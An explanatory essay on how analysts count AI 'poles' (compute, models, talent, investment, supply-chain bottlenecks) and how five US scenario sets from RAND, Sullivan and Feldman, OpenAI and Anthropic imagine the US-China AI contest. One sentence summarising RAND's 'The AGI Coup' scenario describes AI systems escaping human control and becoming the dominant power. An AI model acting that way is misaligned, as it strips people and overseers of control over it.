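# One, two or many AI powers: how analysts build the scenarios and what would break each

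## What a pole is and what AI power consists of

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the world. A world with one is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed these terms to describe which countries may come to control the technology. In a unipolar outcome, one state dominates. In a bipolar outcome, the United States and China dominate, and in a multipolar outcome, other states or blocs also build strong AI without depending on others. Scholars have argued since the 1960s over who counts as a great power and which arrangement lasts, and much of that disagreement also applies to AI.

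### Counting poles

A pole is a state, or a bloc acting as one, strong enough that the others must plan around it. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, give the standard academic definition, in which a pole commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in every component of state capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and institutional competence. Because institutional competence counts, size alone is not enough. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), accepted that the European Union would be another pole if it wielded its collective power like a state, but thought it unlikely to do so for a very long time.

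Polarity is a count of the states above a threshold of power, so a state can rank third in the world and still fall well short of being a pole. Scholars disagree about where the threshold lies. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports a rule of thumb that a system is unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states jointly hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half. Most scholars rely on judgement instead, and their judgements differ. One study classified the world in 1919 as unipolar, another as multipolar with power evenly spread, and a third as multipolar with a few states clearly in front.

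Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tried to use history to set the threshold for counting as a pole. She took the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared each one's strength with the leading state's. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leader's gross domestic product (GDP). The Soviet Union, the standard example of a second pole, reached about 44 percent of American GDP at its peak, yet it occupied American diplomats and military planners for decades. So bipolarity does not require two equal powers, although the Stimson Center describes the two poles as "relatively evenly matched". An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same point as Lind with other cases. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan were both far weaker than the strongest state of their day, but historians count both as poles.

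The number of poles today also depends on how strictly analysts define a pole, and they reach different answers about the same countries. Lind finds a bipolar world. She excludes Japan and Germany because they seem unlikely to build the military power to match their economies, and India and Russia because their military spending falls far below the historical threshold. The Stimson Center gives more weight to the economic gains of middle powers and sees an unbalanced multipolarity. Brooks and Wohlforth still argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar.

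Thresholds are harder to set for AI because analysts have no equivalent of the list Lind used to calibrate hers, which covers 170 years of great powers whose status scholars do not dispute. The Stimson Center notes that the most widely used index of national power relies on measures such as population and steel production, which suit the mechanised wars of the twentieth century. Any count of AI powers depends on the threshold the analyst chose, so it helps to know what that threshold is.

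Polarity also differs from influence. Ikenberry and colleagues use "unipolar" only for the distribution of material resources, and keep "hegemony" and "empire" for political relationships. Monteiro distinguishes the three terms more sharply in *Unrest Assured*. An empire abolishes the legal equality of states. Under hegemony, the other states survive, but the strongest state controls how all of them behave abroad. In a unipolar system, one state has far more power than any other, but the rest still act independently on issues that matter more to them than to it.

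People easily confuse these meanings. In 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington denied that the world was unipolar, arguing in part that the United States could not resolve important international issues alone. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had changed the standard, since nobody had ever applied such a test to an earlier leading state. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI. A country far ahead of all others in AI would be a unipole. A country with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, would be closer to a hegemon. Predicting that a country will gain such an advantage takes much more evidence than predicting that it will be far ahead.

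### Which arrangement lasts

The classic debate is about "stability", a confusing term because it can mean durability or peace, and a system can last for decades while being violent throughout. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose ideas underlie most later work on polarity, defined stability in 1964 as both durability and peaceful adjustment. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition, and Monteiro recounts that Waltz later called combining the two an error.

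Waltz himself argued for two poles, and Wayman summarises his reasons in *Bipolarity and War*. During the Cold War each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, which deterred both from attacking. Each was also so much stronger than its allies that it could restrain them, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. And a government with one serious rival to watch makes fewer misjudgements than a government with five. The argument assumes that neither pole needs an ally to survive and that neither can disarm the other. Wayman contrasts this with 1914, when Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary. Germany could not risk losing it, so it backed Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia without limit, and a regional dispute became a world war. Even admirers of bipolarity do not call it relaxed, and the political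 scientist Barry Posen, whom Lind quotes, described it as "a system of chronic overreaction".

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles to many. First, while two camps face each other in every dispute, states in a system with several poles can be opponents on one issue and partners on another. These cross-cutting ties keep any single hostility from hardening. Second, more poles divide each government's attention. Among *n* poles there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two poles make one relationship and five make ten. A government that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives each 1/(*n* − 1) of it, or a quarter when there are five poles. An arms race needs sustained attention to one opponent, so it becomes harder to keep going. The argument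 depends on states having different partners on different issues and on distraction making governments calmer. Waltz agreed that attention would be divided but argued that distracted governments miscalculate.

Wayman later found that both sides could be right, because "bipolar" had been used for two different things: the concentration of power in two states, and the sorting of all other states into two hostile camps. He tested the two separately on major-power wars from 1816 to 1965. Concentrated power went with smaller wars, while tight two-camp alliances went with more frequent war in the twentieth century, though not in the nineteenth. This is correlational evidence from a small number of great powers, so it should not carry much weight as a forecast, but the distinction is very useful. Europe in the early 1970s still had two dominant powers, yet trade and looser alliances had blurred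 the division between the camps. Likewise, if there were two AI powers, every other country could pick a side, or most could buy from both.

The case for one pole came last. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful, because no rival would start a contest for leadership that it could not hope to win. He saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main threat to that dominance. His later article with Brooks shows that the claim depends on three conditions. The leader must be ahead in every component of power, which Britain never was, since France and Russia both had larger armies and military budgets even at the height of its naval and commercial supremacy. The leader must also be offshore, where it frightens its neighbours less. Finally, its potential challengers must be close to one another, so that any of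 them that arms against the leader alarms the others first.

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, called unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations". He argued that dominant states wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states worry about what a dominant state may do later even if it behaves well now. He conceded that he could not predict from his theory when a new balance would form. Monteiro disputed Wohlforth's other claim, that unipolarity is peaceful. Great-power war had become very unlikely, but the United States, the sole great power, kept fighting smaller states and was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended. Monteiro is less pessimistic than Waltz about durability. He holds in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that unipolarity can last in a nuclear world, depending on the leading state's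 strategy.

In 2002, Brooks and Wohlforth cited Chinese intelligence estimates that by 2020 China would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities. They offered this as a sign that no challenger was coming. By Lind's measure, however, great powers have usually had about a third to a half of the leader's strength. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese estimates covered national power in general and Lind's figures are for GDP. Analysts who judge a rival by whether it has caught up can easily miss the arrival of a second pole, and people who follow AI through the gap between the best American and Chinese models run the same risk.

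### The ingredients of AI power

AI power is a state's ability to build, run and spread advanced AI, to deny it to others, and to turn it into economic and military strength. It starts with chips, the specialised processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out the vast number of calculations AI requires. Their combined processing capacity is called compute. Data centres house thousands of these chips, link them so that they can work on one task, and use very large amounts of electricity. Building AI also takes talent, meaning researchers and engineers, and capital, the money spent before any revenue comes in. Together these produce models, which are the trained systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. AI power also depends on adoption, the everyday use of models by companies, public agencies and armed forces, which scholars of technology call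 diffusion.

Analysts often arrange most components of AI power in an "AI stack" of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, where each layer depends on the one before. Every layer also needs talent and capital.

A country can hold different ingredients of AI power in different ways. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented. Capital is mostly private. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. This is a problem for a theory that counts states, because a tally of American models or chips includes assets that the American government cannot simply command. The firms that build frontier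 models have their own interests, and Segal treats them as geopolitical actors. When the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using the company's model Claude in operations in Iran.

Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Running the model, called inference, uses those numbers to answer requests, and each request takes more compute. A country can therefore run models it could not have trained, but it needs chips to do either.

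Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access, so it can also withdraw access. Segal warns that firms could do this to weaker states during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services abroad. They belong to the "deny" part of AI power because they restrict a rival's capacity without adding to that of the country imposing them.

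### Best model, most capacity, most gain

Claims that a country is "winning" at AI usually answer one of three questions, and the answers can name different countries.

Model quality is the easiest component of AI power to check, since anyone with access can run the same tests on different models. It is also the component where the lead can change fastest, because a single release can be enough. Analysts express the gap as a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's.

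A country's AI capacity is how much AI it can train and run, which depends on how many chips it can power. If one country has a slightly better model but another has three times the compute, the second may well get more research, software and military planning out of AI in a year, because it can run many more copies.

Who gains the most power from AI depends on how people use it. Military power can depend only loosely on resources, as several examples from the Stimson Center suggest. In 1939 the United States had the nineteenth-largest military in the world, but five years later it had the strongest by far, because its factories could switch to making weapons. Qatar is extremely rich per head but has too few citizens to field a large army. On paper, Russia's forces should have crushed Ukraine's in 2022, but poor strategy, poor training and corruption weakened them. Similarly, an economy that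 uses a second-rate model in every factory and ministry might gain more than one that invents the best model but uses it little.

Segal reports that many middle powers, with governments in Europe, the Gulf and Asia among them, hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. He is doubtful, because advanced models might be able to develop their successors. If they can, the country with the best model and the compute to exploit it pulls further ahead with each generation, and the followers never catch up. If progress runs into bottlenecks instead, good adopters have time to profit from somebody else's invention. Which of these happens matters most for how far the three answers can diverge.

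## How many AI powers there are today

On some measures the United States is so far ahead in AI that it looks like the only power, while on others China is level or ahead. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, but China accounted for 74 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024. Analysts who count one, two or three powers mostly accept the same figures, but they disagree about which figures matter and how large a share a country needs to count as a power.

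### Compute

Segal takes his compute figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. In May 2025 it estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. The estimate was based on a list of clusters that covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

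The newest estimate, published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, tracks where the chips end up. Based mainly on customs records, it puts 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 18 percent everywhere else. The earlier estimate gave China 15 percent, but the two count different things, so the difference is poor evidence that China lost ground. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 percent. It measures compute by electrical power, which slightly overstates China's share because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

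Smuggling makes China's share of world AI compute very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its evidence includes interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips inside China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million at the end of 2025. China would then have about 12 percent, or anywhere from 9 to 17 percent across the smuggling range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two other ways to estimate China's total: adding up every chip it could have procured, and working backwards from the compute needed to train and run its models.

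Analysts can also count AI powers by who owns the compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use to train and run them.

The American lead is smaller if the count includes data centres that do work other than AI. The consultancy BCG (2026) puts total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at more than 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. BCG uses the total because it found no comparable public figures for AI alone, but it also cites an estimate that American AI computing power is eight times China's. The number of data centres is an even worse measure because it ignores the size of each site. Stanford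 HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, which would put China fourth.

### Models, researchers and money

For 2024, Segal reports 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The same Stanford report finds that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025, so China did not double its output, even though its count rose from 15 to 30. Segal's 2024 counts are out of date because Epoch AI, which compiles the list, keeps adding older models to it.

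The list also depends on judgement, because Epoch AI's staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. A model counts towards a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so some models count towards more than one country. Each model has equal weight, so South Korea's five count as much as five of OpenAI's. Rather than counting models, the writer Dror Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of those on Epoch AI's list, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

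China's position looks strongest in talent, though much depends on whether analysts count researchers by where they studied or where they work. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* relays another finding from that article, that half the researchers presenting at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in AI, began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. That figure comes from a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong together produced more than half the papers at another conference in 2026, compared with about 32 percent for the United States.

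But many of the best Chinese-trained researchers work for American institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, took a sample of 675 top researchers from NeurIPS 2019 and traced the 100 who had come from China and were working in the United States. KrASIA reports that 87 of them were still there in 2025. However, Stanford HAI finds that the United States now attracts 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers from abroad than it did in 2017.

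Some talent rankings cannot be used to compare the United States with China. Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors puts the United States first with about 220,000, followed by India and Germany, but its data leave out China. BCG says the United States leads in talent, based partly on job titles on LinkedIn, which closed its last Chinese service in 2023.

Private investment is the most lopsided measure. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 total at $344.7 billion, of which American companies received $285.9 billion, Chinese companies $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. Europe as a whole received $20.9 billion, more than China. These figures cover only private financing and omit state money, which matters a great deal in China. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to invest in its priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and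 2023. The private investment figures also omit what large companies spend out of their own revenue. BCG estimates that capital spending by the top technology companies passed $400 billion in the United States in 2025, against $63 billion in China. That ratio is about six to one, compared with 23 to one for private investment.

### Control of the bottlenecks

A country can also have power over AI because it makes something the others cannot replace. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have roughly 85 percent of that market. The American company Micron has the rest. Chipmakers also depend on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials. It produces about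 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips.

Most of these figures come from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group that argues for a coalition of allied countries to counter China's industrial scale. The report divides the AI stack into eight layers: raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, models, communications networks, connected devices and applications. It converts market shares for individual products into scores from 0 to 4, then averages them into a score for each layer. China dominates raw materials and leads in energy, while the allied countries dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

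Rhodium compares China with a "G7+" bloc rather than the United States alone. The bloc includes the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and the whole European Union, plus South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. This is reasonable for a study of what the allies could do together, but it means that Rhodium starts with two sides and could not have found three. Among individual countries, however, Rhodium judges that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all eight layers.

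That path is long, especially in chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States. It based the estimate on tracing semiconductors through tables of what each industry buys from the others.

### Verdicts on power in general

The best-known counts of poles concern power as a whole, and AI is at most a small part of them. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind (2025) compares today's countries with past great powers. The middle half of those powers had GDPs between 17 and 45 percent of the leader's, with a median of 27 percent. By her measure, China's GDP is 130 percent of America's. She also multiplies GDP by GDP per head, to account for wealth as well as size. On that measure China scores 36 percent of the American level, compared with 16 percent for the Soviet Union in 1970. China's military spending is 32 percent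 of America's, which is far below the Soviet level but enough to pass her military test. No third country passes both the economic and the military tests, so Lind calls the world bipolar.

The Stimson Center bases its verdict of unbalanced multipolarity on the growth of middle powers. Lind reports that middle powers' share of world GDP doubled from about 15 percent in 1990 to about 30 percent in 2022, but in her view a state's growth does not change the number of powers until that state crosses the threshold. This dispute is almost entirely about definitions, so better data would not end it.

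BCG publishes a separate index of national power that combines more than 50 indicators into economic, military and soft power, weighted at 45, 30 and 25 percent. A state or coordinated bloc is a pole if it scores at least 10 overall or at least 15 in one of the three. BCG checked this rule against 1939 and the Cold War, for which historians broadly agree on how many poles there were. For 2025 the United States scores 19, China 14 and a united Europe 13. Germany, Britain and France score 2 each on their own, less than Russia or India. There are therefore three poles if Europe acts together and two if it does not. If Europe instead allied itself tightly with the United States, BCG expects their bloc would vastly outrank China.

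### Verdicts on AI

Segal calls the AI world bipolar without setting a threshold. He relies on the distribution of compute, models and researchers, in which the United States and China lead. BCG agrees in its separate study of AI, calling the two countries AI superpowers. It scores each country on 19 variables covering capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For most variables, the leading country scores 1 and the others get a proportional fraction. BCG then averages these scores within each of the six groups.

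BCG's compute score puts China closer to the United States than a count of AI chips would. The score averages total data-centre capacity with legal access to the best chips, and a country under strict export controls still gets 0.5 for access. On that basis, China would score at least about 0.55, against 1 for the United States. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that China has about one-seventh as much AI compute as the United States.

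The general thresholds were not designed for AI, and they give different results when applied to the AI figures. The Stimson Center's rule of thumb is that a system is unipolar when one state has half of all power resources. The United States has more than half of the world's compute, private AI investment and notable models, so by this rule AI is unipolar. Under Lind's range of 17 to 45 percent of the American level, the result depends on the measure and the date. China's compute was inside the range in Epoch AI's May 2025 figures, at 20 percent, but is just below it in the October 2026 figures, at 14 percent. China is well above the range on notable models, at 60 percent, and far below it on private investment, at 4 percent. China's share of compute is almost exactly at BCG's cut-off of 10, and the uncertainty over smuggled chips is large enough to put it on either side.

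A stricter standard would leave no AI powers. The Stimson Center quotes Waltz's view that a state cannot be a great power if the strongest states vastly outmatch it in any one element of power. China is that far behind in advanced chips, as is the United States in refining critical materials. The looser test, whether other states must plan around a country, gives the most sensible answer. The United States has designed its chip export controls largely around China, and almost every other government has to plan around both. That supports Segal's verdict of bipolarity, although the gap between the two poles is very wide.

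### The effective number of poles

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to calculate the effective number of poles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each *s* is one country's share, written as a fraction. If one country has everything, N is 1. If two countries have half each, N is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and if three countries have equal shares, N is 3. Squaring gives small shares very little weight. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

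Segal's figures for May 2025 put the United States at 0.75, China at 0.15 and all other countries, treated as one bloc, at 0.10. The squares of these shares add up to 0.595 (0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.01), and 1 / 0.595 is about 1.7. The same calculation with his counts of 40, 15 and 3 notable models gives about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation with other data and groups countries the same way.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Effective number |
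|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| AI compute since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Notable models, 2024 (older count) | 69% | 26% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 1.4 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12% | 74% | 14% | 1.7 |
| All data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 54% | 33% | 13% (EU only) | 2.4 |

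Most of the results lie between one and two. The two highest come from the weakest measures of AI capacity: a count of models that ignores their size, and a count of data centres that includes ordinary ones. Measures with the same result can have different leaders. Patents and GPU clusters both give 1.7, but China is far ahead on patents and the United States is far ahead on clusters.

The number also does not show whether there is a real second power. For compute, it rose from 1.7 to 1.8 even though China's share fell, because the share held by all other countries grew from 10 to 18 percent. Those countries do not act as one, and if many small states hold that 18 percent separately, the result is about 1.9. The number would also be 1.8 if one country had two-thirds of all compute and a single rival had the rest. Most people would call that world bipolar, but they might well hesitate to say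 the same of a world split 72, 10 and 18 percent.

Alliances can change the result more than any new data. If every country outside China sided with the United States, that bloc would have 90 percent of compute and China 10 percent, and the effective number would fall to 1.2. This case is extreme because many of those countries would rather deal with both. Counting compute by location also understates China's use, because Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, as Rhodium Group points out.

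The formula also counts a chip as belonging to the country where it is located, regardless of who made it. If Taiwan stopped exporting, the chips in American data centres would keep running, but the United States could add new ones only much more slowly. China also depends on foreign companies, which still supply about three-quarters of its market for chipmaking equipment. The United States has more than seven times China's share of compute, but its lead will stay that large only while Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands keep supplying it and largely refuse to supply China.

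## The published scenario sets and the questions they turn on

Analysts build a scenario set by choosing two or three uncertain questions, called axes, and giving each a few possible answers. Every combination of answers becomes a scenario, so two questions with two answers each give four scenarios, and three such questions give eight. The method makes planners consider combinations they might otherwise ignore, but it also hides many possibilities, because anything not chosen as an axis tends to stay the same in every scenario.

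Five scenario sets published between July 2025 and October 2026 consider which countries will hold power over AI. They contain 26 scenarios in all. All five sets are American, and none uses the number of poles as an axis, so readers have to work out whether each scenario is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar.

### Two sets from the policy world

The earliest and broadest set comes from RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded institute for defence research. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* for American policymakers, with money from donors and from RAND's own income. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will transform the world. Their eight scenarios combine two answers to how centralised AGI development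 is (one actor leads or several race closely) with four answers to who gains power (the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops).

In four of the eight scenarios, several developers compete. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", firms in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it fastest and restrict their rivals' access to the chips they need. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach rough parity and face each other with autonomous weapons. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI turns out to be cheap, so small states, companies and criminals all get it and governments cannot cope. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which the United States and China both quietly evade.

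In the other four, one actor is ahead. In The New '90s, American companies work so closely with their government that everyone else falls more than a year behind. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits centralised rule, and China spreads its influence while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. In The AGI Coup, AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, such as threatening Taiwan.

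The second axis classifies outcomes by their effect on the United States and its rivals, so RAND places Cold War 2, the clearest case of two equal powers, among the outcomes that favour American adversaries, because parity would end the American lead. Pavel and colleagues considered a separate category in which both countries gain on the rest of the world, which is close to the definition of a bipolar world. They merged it into the other categories because such gains usually favour one side.

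RAND also interviewed 26 experts in AI and geopolitics, which is more outside checking than the other four sets report. It showed them an earlier draft, organised around whether governments managed to control AGI, and rebuilt the set using their comments. The experts never saw the final eight scenarios. They regularly named centralisation as a critical factor, and it became an axis. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may give too much weight to technical factors because most of the interviewees were AI specialists.

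The RAND team chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and gave them no dates. They left out the possibility that AI progress levels off on its own. In the two scenarios where development stops, the cause is a treaty or a war.

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) do include a levelling-off, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the Biden administration imposed broad chip export controls on China, so he has a record to defend. Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions with two answers each:

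- Will progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will AI remain "bounded and jagged", very good at some tasks, poor at others and eventually up against limits?
- Will rivals find a breakthrough hard or easy to copy?
- Is China racing to build the best models, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to copy American advances later?

| World | AI progress | Copying | Is China racing? | Result |
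|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | An arms race for a lasting lead |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | A brief American monopoly |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
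| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | American inventions, widely copied, and a contest over deployment |

Whether a policy is wise can depend on which world it is used in. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them, and perhaps mount a second Manhattan Project. In World Seven, controls would do less good and might even harm America's effort to spread its own systems. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to take the world they think most likely as a base case, then test each policy against the other worlds.

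In the table, the United States is clearly alone at the top in Worlds Two, Four and Six, and China is not racing in any of them. American dominance in this set therefore depends heavily on China choosing not to race, a point Sullivan and Feldman do not stress. That choice may not last. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would start racing almost at once, which would turn World Two into something like World One just when the lead mattered most.

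Beijing might reach superintelligence first in World One, but no world starts with China ahead or ends with China dominant. RAND and OpenAI both include an outcome in which China is dominant.

### Two sets from AI companies

OpenAI's scenario set looks only two years ahead and has two axes, compute and adoption. Sam Brannen, of the company's intelligence and investigations team, presented it in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, an issue of OpenAI's newsletter *The Prompt* from around the turn of 2026. OpenAI has a large stake in the subject, since it sells models around the world and is building data centres in four American states.

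In America's AI Century, the United States clears the obstacles to building data centres and takes a commanding lead in models and adoption. In Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead at every layer, from chips to applications. The other two scenarios are mixed. In The US Standard, American data-centre construction slows and China gains compute, but American companies still win most of the world's customers because their models are better and the United States has more allies. In China's AI+ World, the United States keeps adding compute, but more and more countries choose Chinese AI because it is cheaper and easier to customise.

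The mixed scenarios are the most interesting because the two axes favor different countries. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US-China AI Race* counts two of the four futures as possible Chinese victories. That count must include China's AI+ World, so the country with more customers can win even while its rival is still adding compute. This is a surprising result for OpenAI, given how much it spends on compute.

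Brannen opens by claiming that "only two countries in the world can build AI at scale", and other countries appear in his scenarios only as customers. He does not use the speed of AI progress as an axis.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, compares only two futures, one in which the United States and its allies have a commanding lead and one in which China is roughly level with them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of copying American models, and the paper calls for policies that would hold those developers back.

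Anthropic argues that compute matters more than any other input and that China does not have enough of it. Chinese companies have stayed close anyway, partly because their researchers are very good and partly because they use two workarounds. They get American chips, either by smuggling them in or by renting them in foreign data centres. They also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington blocks both routes, but that China will stay close if it does not.

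In the first scenario, China does not match the leading American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI, and this strengthens the lead further. In the second scenario, China's models are slightly weaker, but it puts them to use faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across much of the world, especially in poorer countries, and run cheap, adequate models on older chips.

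The second scenario is milder than Anthropic's introduction to it, which has Chinese firms catching up and "even overtaking America". In the scenario itself, their models are still a few months behind. Anthropic puts today's gap at "at least several months", so the gap in its bad scenario is close to the present one. Most of the harm comes from faster Chinese adoption, at home and abroad. Anthropic treats adoption as part of the contest, in which it names four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the transition. It says almost nothing about the fourth.

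In both sets, the best American outcome begins with the policy the company wants. OpenAI's begins with construction, and in *Seizing the AI opportunity* the company asks Washington to work with industry to build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. Anthropic's begins with denying China chips and access to models. This does not make either company wrong, but it is a reason to look for scenarios in which the policy works as intended but does not produce an American lead. OpenAI has one, China's AI+ World, in which the United States builds its data centres and China gains anyway, but Anthropic has none in which Washington tightens its controls and China keeps up.

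### Ding's objection to Anthropic's two futures

About two weeks after the paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized it in his newsletter ChinAI, in a piece titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. One of his seven objections is that Anthropic offers a false choice between supporting American leadership as the company defines it and accepting that authoritarian AI will rule.

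Ding first argues that Anthropic is too quick to infer that if China keeps pace in AI, repression will take hold around the world. He compares this with the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Ding also quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure would make other governments more repressive unless they already leaned that way.

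He also argues that countries have no wholly American or wholly Chinese AI to choose between. The American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and used to offer a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove censorship. Anthropic itself cites a Financial Times report that supports Ding's argument. According to the report, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which makes those models Chinese at one layer of the AI stack and American at another.

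Ding thought other scenarios more likely than Anthropic's two but did not write them out. Anthropic treats American policy and Chinese progress as if they always moved together. If they don't, two more scenarios are possible. In one, Washington tightens its controls but China keeps up, by making better chips or by getting more out of those it has. Supporters of tighter controls most need to think about this case. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open but the United States still pulls ahead because its companies have far more money.

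Still, a two-way contrast has some advantages. Anthropic wanted to illustrate what one set of decisions could change, and two futures are easier to follow than eight. There is also good reason to include only two contenders. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* concludes that mid-sized economies probably face "insurmountable barriers" to building frontier models alone, given the concentration of compute, talent and data. Ding expects AI to take decades to change economies and armies, but one of his readers replied that he had been too dismissive of very rapid progress. If AI soon begins to improve itself, the next two years matter much more and a stark choice is easier to defend.

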